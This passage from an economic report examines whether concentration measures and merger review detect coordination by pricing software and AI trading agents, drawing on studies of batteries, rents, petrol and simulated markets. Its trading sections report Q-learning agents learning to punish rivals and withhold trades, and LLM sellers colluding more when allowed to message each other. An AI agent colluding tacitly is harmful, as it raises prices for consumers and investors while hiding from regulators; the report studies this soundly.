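Suppose the clearing price is $150 per MWh. A battery is selling 15 MW and holding back another 20 MW, and its stored energy would be worth $138 per MWh later. Selling the extra 20 MW would lower the price to $146. Over an hour, the owner would earn 20 × ($146 − $138) = $160 on the extra sales and lose 15 × ($150 − $146) = $60 on what it was already selling, for a gain of $100. If other owners' batteries with the same provider are selling 40 MW, those owners would lose a total of 40 × $4 = $160.

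The sale is worth $100 - 160w$ dollars, where the conduct weight $w$ is the weight given to the other owners' profits. An owner that cares only about its own profit ($w = 0$) should make the sale, but it is no longer worth making if the pricing software sets $w$ above 0.625.

A single case could have many explanations, so Eschenbaum tested about 46,700 such changes, using 12 batteries run by Tesla's software and seven run by Fluence's. The estimated conduct weight minimizes unexplained forgone profit, with large amounts counting more than proportionally. When a provider's share of the battery capacity offered near the clearing price was roughly 30 to 70 percent, the estimate was at least 0.75 and mostly exactly 1, and the data ruled out zero across that range of shares. On average, 2.2 separate firms owned the provider's capacity near the clearing price, and 83 percent of the effect on same-provider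 profits fell on batteries the bidder did not own.

The estimate of 1 is less precise than it sounds. As long as a lower price hurts the other batteries' owners, a higher weight can only make restraint look more sensible, so the estimate tends to be the highest value allowed. When Eschenbaum randomly shuffled the other owners' losses among the Tesla cases, the estimated weight still tended to be 1.

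Shuffling the data did make the fit much worse. With the real data, accounting for the other owners' profits removed 14 to 28 percent of the unexplained total for Tesla, depending on the provider's share. With shuffled data, it rarely removed more than 5 percent. This is good evidence that the weight is above zero, but most of the forgone profit must have some other cause.

### Could the batteries have had other reasons?

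The batteries that shared the bidder's provider explained the restraint better than any of 500 placebo groups, for both Tesla and Fluence. Eschenbaum assembled the placebo groups from batteries with other providers and other owners, matched to the real group in number and capacity. The test was needed because a lower price hurts every battery that is selling, so any group might have seemed to explain the restraint equally well.

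The timing of the bids is evidence against another possible explanation, that a sale may look profitable only once the price is known. The effect was strongest for bids that the software submitted within 15 minutes of the auction, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared for bids submitted more than an hour ahead, when hindsight should matter most.

Owners may also have private costs, such as battery wear or warranty terms. Eschenbaum divided each provider's results into four ranges of its share and calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain them. In six of the eight cases the cost was between $8 and $59 per MWh, and in the other two no such cost could explain the result. The study compares these amounts with $11, the most that its estimates of the value of stored energy changed when the calculation used a coarser or finer grid. But the $11 measures numerical error,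 and real warranty costs could be higher. The placebo groups are better evidence against hidden costs, because wear and warranties don't explain why a battery's restraint should match the interests of its provider's other clients.

Common ownership is harder to rule out and may explain part of the apparent effect of shared software. The test detects owners protecting their own batteries, with an estimated weight of about 1, so a hidden tie between owners could look like an effect of the software. The state owns both CleanCo and Stanwell, which use Tesla's software in Queensland. The study also lists Eku Energy as a partner in two Fluence-run batteries in Victoria.

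### What the 30 percent threshold means

When the share was below about 30 percent, Eschenbaum found no sign that software protected other clients' profits, even though there were enough cases to detect an effect as large as the one above 30 percent. Eschenbaum treats this as a real threshold.

The software's objective need not change at that point. In the example above, suppose the provider's other clients were selling 20 MW instead of 40. They would lose only $80 from the extra sale, less than the owner's gain of $100, so even software with a conduct weight of 1 would make it. A small provider's software could therefore give other clients' profits as much weight as a large provider's does and still withhold little output. This explanation would fit a gradual increase better than the steep one in the data, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of an effect below 30 percent as proof that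 the conduct weight there is zero.

Above 70 percent, the test is less informative because one owner usually holds most of the provider's capacity near the clearing price, leaving few other owners whose profits the software could protect. Competition may be just as weak at those levels, or weaker.

The 30 percent also covers only batteries with offers within one price band of the clearing price, so it isn't an ordinary market share. Eschenbaum estimates that 30 to 70 percent on this measure corresponds to roughly 20 to 60 percent of installed battery capacity. A provider's share of all electricity would be much smaller. The resemblance to the 30 percent share in the American merger guidelines is therefore no reason to adopt the same number.

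The estimated cost to consumers is about $5.5 million a year, $3.1 million from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's. Eschenbaum calculated this figure by taking the most profitable sale each battery passed up, finding how much that sale would have lowered the regional price, and multiplying by regional demand. The median price difference was $1.28 per MWh.

That is a small sum for a market that supplies most of Australia, but it is probably an underestimate. The calculation changes one battery's bid at a time, but several batteries holding back together would raise prices more. It also leaves out six days of extremely high prices, when withholding may be most profitable. The battery fleet is also growing quickly. At the end of 2025, batteries made up 46 percent of the projects waiting to connect to the grid.

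### Apartment rents in the United States

American apartment rentals have the largest known gap between concentration measured by owner and concentration measured by software provider. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) report owner-level HHIs below 80 in every metropolitan area where they tested for coordination. A merger reviewer who measured concentration by owner would consider these markets extremely competitive. In Seattle, however, the HHI by pricing software was close to 3,000.

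Calder-Wang and Kim tracked rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, with more than 37,000 buildings by the end. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to identify which software each management company used. Almost all users had either RealPage's YieldStar or Rainmaker's Lease Rent Options (LRO). The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings uses a RealPage algorithm. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommended rents.

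A program's users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program. Strong local demand would also have raised rents, but it should have filled the buildings. The number of neighbours using the other program made no significant difference.

High costs could still explain high rents with low occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of tenants' choices in ten cities. If a typical building raised its rent by 1 percent, it would lose about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If every building in the data did so, together they would lose only 1.3 percent, because tenants would have fewer cheap alternatives. Landlords who set rents jointly could therefore charge a good deal more than landlords who compete.

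The model can infer a building's costs from its rent, but the result depends on whether it assumes that landlords maximise their own profit or the joint profit of everyone using the same software. If the assumption is right, the inferred costs should be unrelated to things that affect only competition, such as how closely nearby buildings resemble one another. For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted significantly better for users of each program. The test found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups of users.

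Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced with the software in 2019. Across about 4.2 million apartments, that comes to $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives the annual total as about $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. Calder-Wang and Kim think the true effect is larger, because landlords without the software would probably raise their rents as well.

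RealPage bought the rival program LRO in December 2017, which gave it more than 95 percent of users and created a rare test of the provider-level HHI. If concentration among providers raised rents, rents should have risen most where the two programs had previously split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the merger had no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year.

The likely reason is that RealPage kept the programs and their databases separate. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the monthly markup would have been $53 instead of $25 if all of RealPage's clients had priced jointly. The provider-level HHI would not have shown this distinction. An authority would need to ask who owns the programs and which of them share data and calculations. Calder-Wang and Kim report that RealPage had more than 80 percent of the market by February 2026.

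The researchers never saw the code, so it is unclear how the coordination came about. The software might be designed to maximise joint profit, or it might underestimate how readily tenants leave when rents go up. That mistake would raise the rents that all its users charge, even if none of them cared about a rival's profit.

Critics also argue that apartments are a poor setting for coordination. According to an article in PYMNTS that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building can't take in many tenants from neighbouring buildings. Competition then holds rents down less, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating, which could explain why the estimated effect is only $25. Landlords may also leave apartments empty for a while in the hope that demand improves, which could produce high rents and vacancies without coordination. But that doesn't explain why both would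 rise with the number of neighbouring buildings using the same program.

The dispute is partly about how shared data affects rents by itself. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note that pooling information can change rents even if every landlord acts alone. Their preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, tries to separate that effect from collusion.

### Petrol stations in Germany

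Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Because stations that choose new software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

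Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just helped stations price better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. A December 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues found that in places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. A working paper by Assad from the same year reports an average increase of 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent where both of the two stations had adopted it.

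These figures are increases in margins, so pump prices would rise by a much smaller percentage. If a station buys petrol at €1.50 a litre and sells it at €1.60, a 28 percent higher margin adds 2.8 cents, or less than 2 percent of the price.

Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition". The owner-level HHI would not have revealed this, since two stations with equal market shares have an HHI of 5,000 both before and after they buy software. The provider-level HHI might not have either. Abrupt changes in pricing can suggest that a station uses an algorithm, but they don't identify the supplier. The stations may have shared a provider, or their separate programs may have learned not to undercut each other, as Q-learning programs did in the laboratory.

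### Higher prices without shared software

Prices can also rise when rivals use different software and none of it learns. Many online shops use repricers, programs that follow fixed rules, like the ones the two Amazon booksellers used. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023), cited by Calder-Wang and Kim, found that repricers can raise prices.

A simple example shows why. Two sellers each sell $100 - 2p + P$ units, where $p$ is the seller's own price and $P$ is the rival's, and supplying a unit costs nothing. If both set prices at the same time, each charges $33.33.

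Now suppose the second seller installs software that reacts immediately to the first seller's price. The software sets the second seller's most profitable price, which is $25 plus a quarter of the first seller's price. The first seller now has less reason to cut its price, because it knows the second seller's price will fall too. Its best price becomes $35.71, and the software sets the second seller's at $33.93. Both prices have gone up, and the seller with the software gains more because its price is also slightly lower than its rival's.

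Both sellers still care only about their own profit, so the conduct weight is zero. The owner-level and provider-level HHIs are both still about 5,000. Here one seller's speed raises the price, so limiting a provider's market share wouldn't help.

### What the software does well

Harrington points out in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a shared algorithm, unlike an ordinary price-fixing agreement, can bring efficiencies. Its prices can follow market conditions more closely than prices a seller could set alone.

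Apartments are the clearest example. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with pricing software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2009 to 2011, landlords without software set markups about 49 percent higher than would have been best even for themselves. Correcting that mistake helps both landlords and tenants, because lower rents fill apartments that would have stood empty.

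In the recovery, the software raised rents. Landlords without it were slow to increase theirs, and from 2016 to 2019 their markups were about 29 percent below the most profitable level. The software corrected this too, which mostly benefited landlords. In Seattle in 2009, few buildings used the software, and on balance it lowered its users' rents. By 2019, many more buildings used it, and faster adjustment and coordination both pushed rents up.

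Better information brought similar gains in the Australian battery market. Eschenbaum found that changing the energy bid would have earned the owner more than a dollar in 21.7 percent of sampled cases before the operator began publishing regional energy levels, and in 8.8 percent afterwards. Batteries also offered energy at lower prices when it was plentiful and at higher prices when it was scarce, which helps save it for when people need it most. But the disclosure also made the bids of batteries that shared a software provider more similar. A regulator that publishes more data to make a market efficient may therefore also make the clients of the market's largest software provider behave more alike.

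## Do the same measures work for AI trading agents?

Concentration measures work less well for trading agents than for pricing agents, mainly because traders can gain market power by trading less, which lowers their market share. The measures also miss small traders that use similar models and all buy or sell at once.

Market power looks different in securities trading because no seller sets a shelf price. Market makers, firms that stand ready to trade with anyone, buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. If they stop competing, this gap, called the spread, widens and investors pay more to trade. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes simulations by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers settled on spreads above the competitive level.

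Traders with private information have another kind of power. Their orders push the price towards what the asset is worth, which reduces their own profit. If they all trade less, they earn more and the price reflects less of what they know.

### How traders profit by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to test whether AI agents learn to do this. It extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each period brings a new asset whose true value emerges at the end, much like an option about to expire. The market has four kinds of participant:

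- Informed traders know the true value in advance.
- Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value.
- Uninformed investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy more when the price is below its usual level, without asking why it is low.
- A market maker sees the total orders from informed and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that balances accuracy against the cost of holding assets itself.

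Suppose the usual price is $\bar v$, the true value is $v$, and each extra share bought raises the price by $\lambda$. With $n$ informed traders, the orders that each places under competition and in a perfect cartel are

$$x_{\text{competitive}} = \frac{v-\bar v}{(n+1)\lambda}, \qquad x_{\text{cartel}} = \frac{v-\bar v}{2n\lambda}$$

Suppose two informed traders know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Other traders' buy and sell orders total 4,000 shares and cancel out.

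| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Shares each informed trader buys | 400 | 300 |
| Price | $108 | $106 |
| Profit of each informed trader | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| Gap between price and true value | $4 | $6 |
| Each informed trader's share of all orders | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Collusion makes the price less accurate and costs anyone who sells to the two traders $2 a share. But it also reduces each trader's percentage of trading volume, so together they add 85 points to the HHI instead of 139. An authority that watched trading volume would think their influence had shrunk.

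Each trader has a reason to cheat. If one buys 450 shares while the other still buys 300, the first earns $2,025 and the second only $1,350.

### Two routes to the same profits

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, the kind that learned to punish price cuts in the pricing experiments. Each program's inputs are the last price, the last true value and the current true value, but not the other programs' orders. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

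With two traders, many uninformed investors and little noise, the average collusion index was about 0.75. Profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, close to the 12.5 percent that a perfect cartel of two would gain. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for one period, both programs traded aggressively and lost money in the next period, then returned to holding back. The punishment depended on the price. A tiny disturbance brought no response, while medium and large ones brought responses of similar size. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the collusion index fell to zero.

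With a thousand times more noise, the programs did not respond to a rival's cheating but still earned more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in how the programs learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps and the program loses heavily, so it gives large orders a very low value and stops placing them. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and overvalues large orders, but it keeps placing them, so later results correct the mistake. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the programs end up trading too cautiously.

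More noise strengthens the bias but weakens punishment, because the programs can no longer tell from the price whether anyone cheated. Profits are therefore highest when noise is very low or very high. Patience matters only for punishment. If there are few uninformed investors, only the bias produces excess profits, whatever the noise level. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory could prevent punishment but make the bias worse.

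Under both routes, more collusion meant less accurate prices and lower liquidity, so an order of a given size moved the price more. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 units per period, and the uninformed investors lost about 108. Collusion accounts for only about 10 of those 108 units. The investors would have lost the rest under competition too, because informed traders profit from their information.

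Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none, but they define collusion by traders' behaviour and profits. Brown's objection seems much stronger for collusion through learning bias, where traders don't respond to one another, than for collusion through punishment.

### More traders help, but the index can mislead

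Dou and colleagues tested markets with two to nine informed traders. As they added traders, prices became more accurate and the collusion index fell, though with low noise the index fell only from four traders upwards. Nine equal traders have an HHI of 1,111 among themselves, so this experiment, unlike the pricing experiments, covers markets below the American threshold of 1,800.

Even if the index falls, the harm may not be small. By the formulas above, nine competing traders close 90 percent of the gap between the usual price and the true value, while a cartel of any size closes only half. A perfect cartel of nine would earn 178 percent more than nine competitors. Even at an index of 0.1, profits would therefore be about 18 percent above the competitive level, a larger increase than a perfect cartel of two could achieve.

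In this simulation, the number of informed traders helps predict collusion. A real authority would struggle to use this measure, because orders don't show whether the trader was informed. Shares of total trading combine informed traders with index funds, hedgers and amateurs.

### Language models don't seem to punish

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested Q-learning programs and language models in a version of Kyle's market. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In the main setup, Q-learning programs traded almost as little as a cartel would, but cheating was profitable and the rival never reacted, which supports the learning-bias explanation. With less noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable, so the study gives the punishment explanation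 much less support.

No language model punished a cheating rival unless Tran and Yu told it to. Most earned no more than the competitive profit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Some weaker models placed similar orders regardless of how easily those orders moved the price. The same pair of agents therefore looked highly competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another.

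One small model, trained by playing against copies of itself, learned to set its order equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In one market this happened to produce profits as high as a cartel's, though the model didn't respond to its rival and behaved the same way when trading alone. An authority that saw only profits and market shares couldn't distinguish this behavior from a cartel. The test covers only brief cheating and a limited set of models, so it doesn't rule out that language models can learn to collude in trading.

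Communication between agents may also affect collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Groups of different models weren't always less collusive than groups using one model, much as in Lee's pricing experiment.

### Small traders that move together

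Traders can also move a market together without gaining anything from it. If 100 traders each hold 1 percent of a market, the HHI is 100, about as low as it gets in practice. Their mistakes mostly cancel out if they are independent, but not if they are shared. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their decisions that didn't respond to mispricing. Their figures imply a correlation of just under 0.5 between the models in that part. By the formula that Begin and colleagues used for forecasters, 100 traders with that correlation are equivalent to only about two independent ones. With 1,000 equal-sized traders, the HHI would fall to 10, but they would still be equivalent to about two independent traders.

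Similar behaviour among agents is harmless, even useful, when their shared judgement is right. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced noise traders. But when every agent read the same commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect came from agents following that instruction. Each market contained only one model family, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing families would help.

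It is unclear whether sharing a provider makes models more alike. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more similarly, while having the same provider made no significant difference. They had only 21 pairs, all from the same seven models, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasting errors on events after their training data ended. The average correlation was 0.75 between Claude models and 0.62 across all pairs, which implies about 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. This gap suggests a provider effect, but differences in capability could also explain it.

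The clearest evidence from live markets comes from a narrow study, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 mostly technology stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models recommended buying or selling the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying about 97 percent of the time in calm markets and about 96 percent after a market fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. If the three providers had equal market shares, their HHI would be 3,333, which would wrongly suggest three independent views.

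Zhang's figure leaves out days when a model recommended neither buying nor selling, and the models differed more in how often they recommended either. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5 percent of its calls and Claude in 1.8 percent. The data also cover recommendations rather than trades, so they don't show any effect on prices.

### What a share of trading reveals

An authority can use shares of trading to see whose failure would remove the most orders from a market and which firms to question first after a crash. These shares are much less useful for predicting which model will move the price, because a model's share can change with the news.

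Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. Agents using Mistral's model placed 17.5 percent of the orders in a round when an announcement of layoffs gave only the facts, and 57.4 percent when it also explained the layoffs. The agents' combined orders also switched from net selling to net buying when the explanation was included. The provider-level HHI is 3,333 in both cases if it is calculated from shares of agents, but at least 4,200 with the explanation if it is calculated from shares of orders.

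In another experiment, rewording an announcement greatly changed which models traded but left net buying almost unchanged, because the changes offset one another. So even an accurate, up-to-date measure of a model's share of orders doesn't show whether the model will push the price up or down, or whether other models' trades will offset the effect.

Similar models don't necessarily make markets more prone to herding, in which traders copy one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a replication of a classic experiment, which found that language models relied more on their own information and herded less than human professionals. But agents that never look at one another's trades can still reach the same decision from the same news. Researchers know little about how often this happens, since *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that few studies observe agents trading together in live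 markets.

### How authorities measure dependence on AI suppliers

Financial authorities already track a different kind of concentration, which is how far banks, funds and exchanges depend on the same AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates authorities from major economies, published a report on monitoring this in October 2025. The FSB groups the vulnerabilities under three headings:

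- Criticality is how badly a firm's important services would suffer if the supplier failed.
- Concentration is how many firms depend on the same supplier.
- Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply they could switch to another.

The FSB proposes direct indicators, and proxies where direct data are missing. Its members collect information from surveys, supervisory reports, public and commercial data, and talks with industry. The FSB says this monitoring is still at an early stage and is held back by missing data and inconsistent definitions.

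In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the three most frequently named suppliers received 44 percent of mentions for AI models and 73 percent for cloud computing. Using the same calculation as for the assistant market, the HHI is at least 645 for models and 1,776 for cloud computing. But these are shares of mentions, so a supplier that runs a bank's entire trading operation counts the same as one that summarises its emails. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, also listed dependence on a few suppliers among AI's risks in a 2025 report.

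These indicators are designed mainly to show what happens if a supplier fails, which is a different danger from its customers all trading alike. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, lists the two dangers separately. A bank could stop depending on one supplier by keeping a second model ready, and still make the same trades as everyone else if the two models respond to the market in the same way. The FSB counts such market correlations among the hardest vulnerabilities to monitor.

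### Position limits cap influence directly

Futures markets have long limited how many contracts a single trader may hold. A futures contract commits one side to buy and the other to sell at a set price on a later date, and some contracts end with delivery of wheat, oil or another commodity. In what traders call a corner, one trader holds contracts to buy more wheat than the sellers can deliver, and can make them pay high prices to get out of their obligations.

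The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) caps positions in 25 major commodity contracts to prevent corners. In the spot month, when delivery approaches, the limit is at most 25 percent of the estimated deliverable supply. If sellers could deliver 100 million bushels of wheat and each contract covers 5,000 bushels, the supply equals 20,000 contracts, so no trader may hold more than 5,000 contracts. Firms that use futures to hedge a genuine commercial risk can get exemptions.

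The result depends heavily on the choice of denominator. If traders hold 50,000 contracts in total, a position of 5,000 is only 10 percent of the market and adds 100 points to the HHI, but it is a claim on a quarter of the wheat. A position limit can therefore catch power that a market share would miss. It is little help in assessing a fast trading agent that buys and sells all day but never holds much.

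To stop traders from splitting a large position among several accounts, the CFTC adds together accounts that one person controls. It generally does the same for accounts in which one person owns at least 10 percent, with exemptions for accounts that others manage independently. It also combines the positions of people who act under an express or implied agreement, and positions that one person holds or controls in several accounts or funds with substantially identical trading strategies.

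That last rule covers AI agents only if a person connects the accounts. Suppose ten independent funds rent the same model and each hold contracts for 10 percent of the deliverable wheat. Together they could claim the whole supply, yet none breaks the limit. If one adviser's agent controls the trading for all ten, the CFTC can add their positions together and apply the limit to the total. The result depends on who controls the decisions, which also distinguishes a provider that runs its clients' bids from one that only sells them a tool.

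There is little evidence that position limits prevent manipulation, partly because nobody can count the attempts to corner a market that the limits deterred. In 2012, a federal judge threw out an earlier set of CFTC limits because the agency hadn't first established that they were necessary. The EU extended limits to all commodity derivatives in 2018, then narrowed them in 2021 to farm products and the most important other contracts, partly because the limits were holding back new markets.

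A trader can escape a limit that covers only one exchange, as the hedge fund Amaranth did in 2006. According to a US Senate investigation, it held up to 40 percent of the outstanding natural gas contracts for the coming winter on the New York Mercantile Exchange. When the exchange told it to cut its positions, it did so and built up similar ones on a rival exchange that had no such limits. The CFTC's current rules also count equivalent contracts traded elsewhere. An AI agent could move its positions between markets far faster than Amaranth's traders did, so a limit on agents would need to be at least as broad as the CFTC's rules.

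## Would merger review notice an AI agent becoming dominant?

Merger review would probably miss most of the ways an AI agent could become dominant. A review starts when one firm takes over another, but an agent can come to set most of a market's prices through ordinary software subscriptions. Even when two algorithm providers merge, reviewers may study the market for pricing software without examining the prices the software sets.

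### What triggers a filing

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires firms to notify the Justice Department and the FTC before large acquisitions. It covers purchases of assets, voting shares, or controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. The deal must also exceed a size threshold, which is $133.9 million for 2026 according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

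EU merger review applies when one firm gains lasting decisive influence over another and the firms' turnover is high enough. Under the main turnover test, firms must file if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Filing in the UK is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a merger if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, or if both firms supply the same product and their combined share is at least 25 percent. Although this last test uses market share, it applies only when there is a merger.

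A contract that lets a provider's software set a seller's prices is unlikely to count as a change of control. EU law recognises control by contract, but the Commission expects such a contract to hand over a firm's management and resources for a very long time, with no early exit. The seller here still chooses its own products, staff and investments, and can usually cancel.

### Becoming dominant without a deal

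In the ten-seller market, suppose every seller starts with software it wrote itself, so the owner-level and provider-level HHIs are both 1,000. Six sellers then subscribe to provider A and three to provider B. A's first subscriber leaves the provider-level HHI unchanged. The second raises it by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, the third by 400, and so on up to 1,000 for the sixth. B's subscribers add another 600, bringing the total to 4,600. Because no firm has acquired another, none of them has to file for merger review.

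| Event | Owner-level HHI | Provider-level HHI | Must the firms file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sellers use their own software | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Six subscribe to A and three to B | 1,000 | 4,600 | No |
| One of A's users then buys one of B's and moves it to A | 1,200 | 5,400 | If the deal is large enough |
| A instead buys B | 1,000 | 8,200 | If the deal is large enough |
| A instead persuades B's three users to switch | 1,000 | 8,200 | No |

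Other routes to dominance also involve no acquisition:

- A seller with a better agent could grow from 10 to 40 percent of the market by winning customers, or by running copies of the agent in new product lines. If the other nine shrink equally, the owner-level HHI doubles to 2,000.
- B could stop developing its own software and sell A's under its own brand, using a non-exclusive licence. Counting by brand, the provider-level HHI would stay at 4,600, but one program would price 90 percent of sales.
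- If A and B rent the same underlying model, an update to it could change how 90 percent of the market sets prices overnight. Every version of the HHI would stay the same.

Merger law deliberately excludes internal growth, since a firm usually grows because customers prefer what it sells. That reasoning is weaker for pricing software, because sellers choose the software but their customers pay the prices it sets. A program could therefore win clients by keeping prices high. Harrington and Ortner's model gives a reason to doubt that providers would do this, since sellers that don't subscribe would benefit from the high prices too.

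### When one provider buys another

If A buys B, a normal review would find a serious problem in the market for pricing software. A has two thirds of that market and B has one third, excluding the seller that wrote its own software, so the merger would create a monopoly. Reviewers would ask whether subscription fees would rise and whether the software would get worse.

Merger authorities might not look at the market in which the ten sellers compete, because no seller changes hands and the owner-level HHI stays at 1,000. But combining providers with 60 and 30 percent shares raises the provider-level HHI by 2 × 60 × 30 = 3,600. At a conduct weight of 0.5, the adjusted HHI rises from 2,800 to 4,600. With an elasticity of 2, the average markup under the Cournot formula rises from 14 to 23 percent. These figures depend entirely on the assumed weight, but a review confined to software would leave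 out the effect.

Customers' complaints are also a poor guide here. Authorities often ask a merging firm's customers what they expect, and customers who fear higher prices have good reason to object. A's customers, however, are the sellers, who would dislike a higher fee but might gain much more from weaker competition among themselves.

A merger between two sellers can also move more of the market onto one program. When one of A's users buys one of B's users and switches it to A, the owner-level HHI rises by 200 points, to 1,200, while the provider-level HHI rises by 800 points. The owner-level HHI is still too low for the American presumption and within the range that EU guidelines treat as normally harmless.

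### The Lease Rent Options review

RealPage's 2017 purchase of Lease Rent Options (LRO) was a merger of this kind. The sale was announced on 28 February and the Justice Department cleared it in late November, according to The Rainmaker Group's *Company expects the transaction to close in December* (2017). HousingWire's *RealPage completes $300 million acquisition of Lease Rent Options* gives the price as $300 million and reports that the parties had expected to close by mid-year. The department conducted a second, more detailed review but allowed the deal without going to court.

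ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on what the department examined. A paralegal who worked on the review said it focused narrowly on the effect on rival makers of similar software. Staff talked to competitors and large rental companies, but not to renters or their advocates. Another source said that some career staff were worried and that political appointees decided not to sue, partly because the department was preparing to challenge AT&T's merger with Time Warner. Both sources were anonymous, and the department hasn't published its reasoning, so this account may be incomplete.

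How concentrated the deal looked depended on the definition of the market. RealPage's chief executive, Steve Winn, told investors that the company's biggest competitor was landlords' own pricing, whether manual or with in-house systems. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop YieldStar, told ProPublica that LRO was its only significant competitor. Each program priced about 1.5 million apartments, so the rise in the HHI can be worked out for three possible markets:

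| Market | Share of each program | Rise in HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 million rental homes | 3.3% | 22 |
| The 19 million in buildings with five or more homes | 7.9% | 125 |
| Homes priced with commercial software | about 47.5% | about 4,500 |

The last row assumes that the two programs equally split the 95 percent of users that RealPage had after the deal. Winn's view leads to one of the first two rows and Roper's to the last. None of the rows measures competition between landlords, where the owner-level HHI didn't change.

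A merger review that relied mainly on talking to landlords could easily have missed harm to tenants. Bisnow's *RealPage Bought Rainmaker's LRO For $300M* gives LRO's 2016 revenue as $36 million, or about $2 a month per apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim later estimated that coordination added $25 a month to the rent of an apartment priced with LRO or RealPage's own program. A landlord who gained anything close to $25 would have little reason to object if the $2 fee doubled.

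LRO's main developer told ProPublica that he had relied on public market data to avoid concerns about collusion, whereas YieldStar drew on private data from RealPage's clients. The merger could therefore bring many more landlords into one pool of private data. When the deal closed, Winn announced a plan to integrate the products, but RealPage kept the databases separate for years, and LRO still priced about 1.5 million apartments in 2023. The waiting period was long over by then, so RealPage could have moved those landlords to its main program without filing again.

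Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents in the year after the merger, so there is no good evidence that clearing it harmed tenants in the short run. The department could still have required RealPage to keep the databases separate as a condition of approval. In 2024 it sued RealPage, alleging, among other things, that the company used landlords' sensitive data to maintain a monopoly in pricing software.

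The purchase price is also a poor guide to how much of a market a provider influences. RealPage paid $200 for each apartment that LRO priced. At that rate, a firm today could buy a program that prices nearly 670,000 apartments without exceeding the American filing threshold.

### How agents change coordinated effects

A merger can raise prices in two main ways. The merged firm may charge more on its own, because some customers who leave one product will now buy another of its products. Or the remaining sellers may find tacit collusion easier, which authorities call a coordinated effect.

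Under the 2023 American guidelines, any one of three facts is enough to infer a risk of coordination: the market is highly concentrated, firms in it have coordinated or tried to, or the merger would remove a maverick, a seller whose aggressive pricing restrains the others. EU courts have traditionally asked whether firms could monitor one another, punish cheating, and withstand reactions from customers and outside rivals.

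Pricing agents mostly make monitoring easier, as both the American guidelines and the Commission's draft acknowledge. But if sellers' agents negotiate a separate price with each buyer's agent, rivals may see less than they do now. Buyers' agents can also find outside sellers quickly, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

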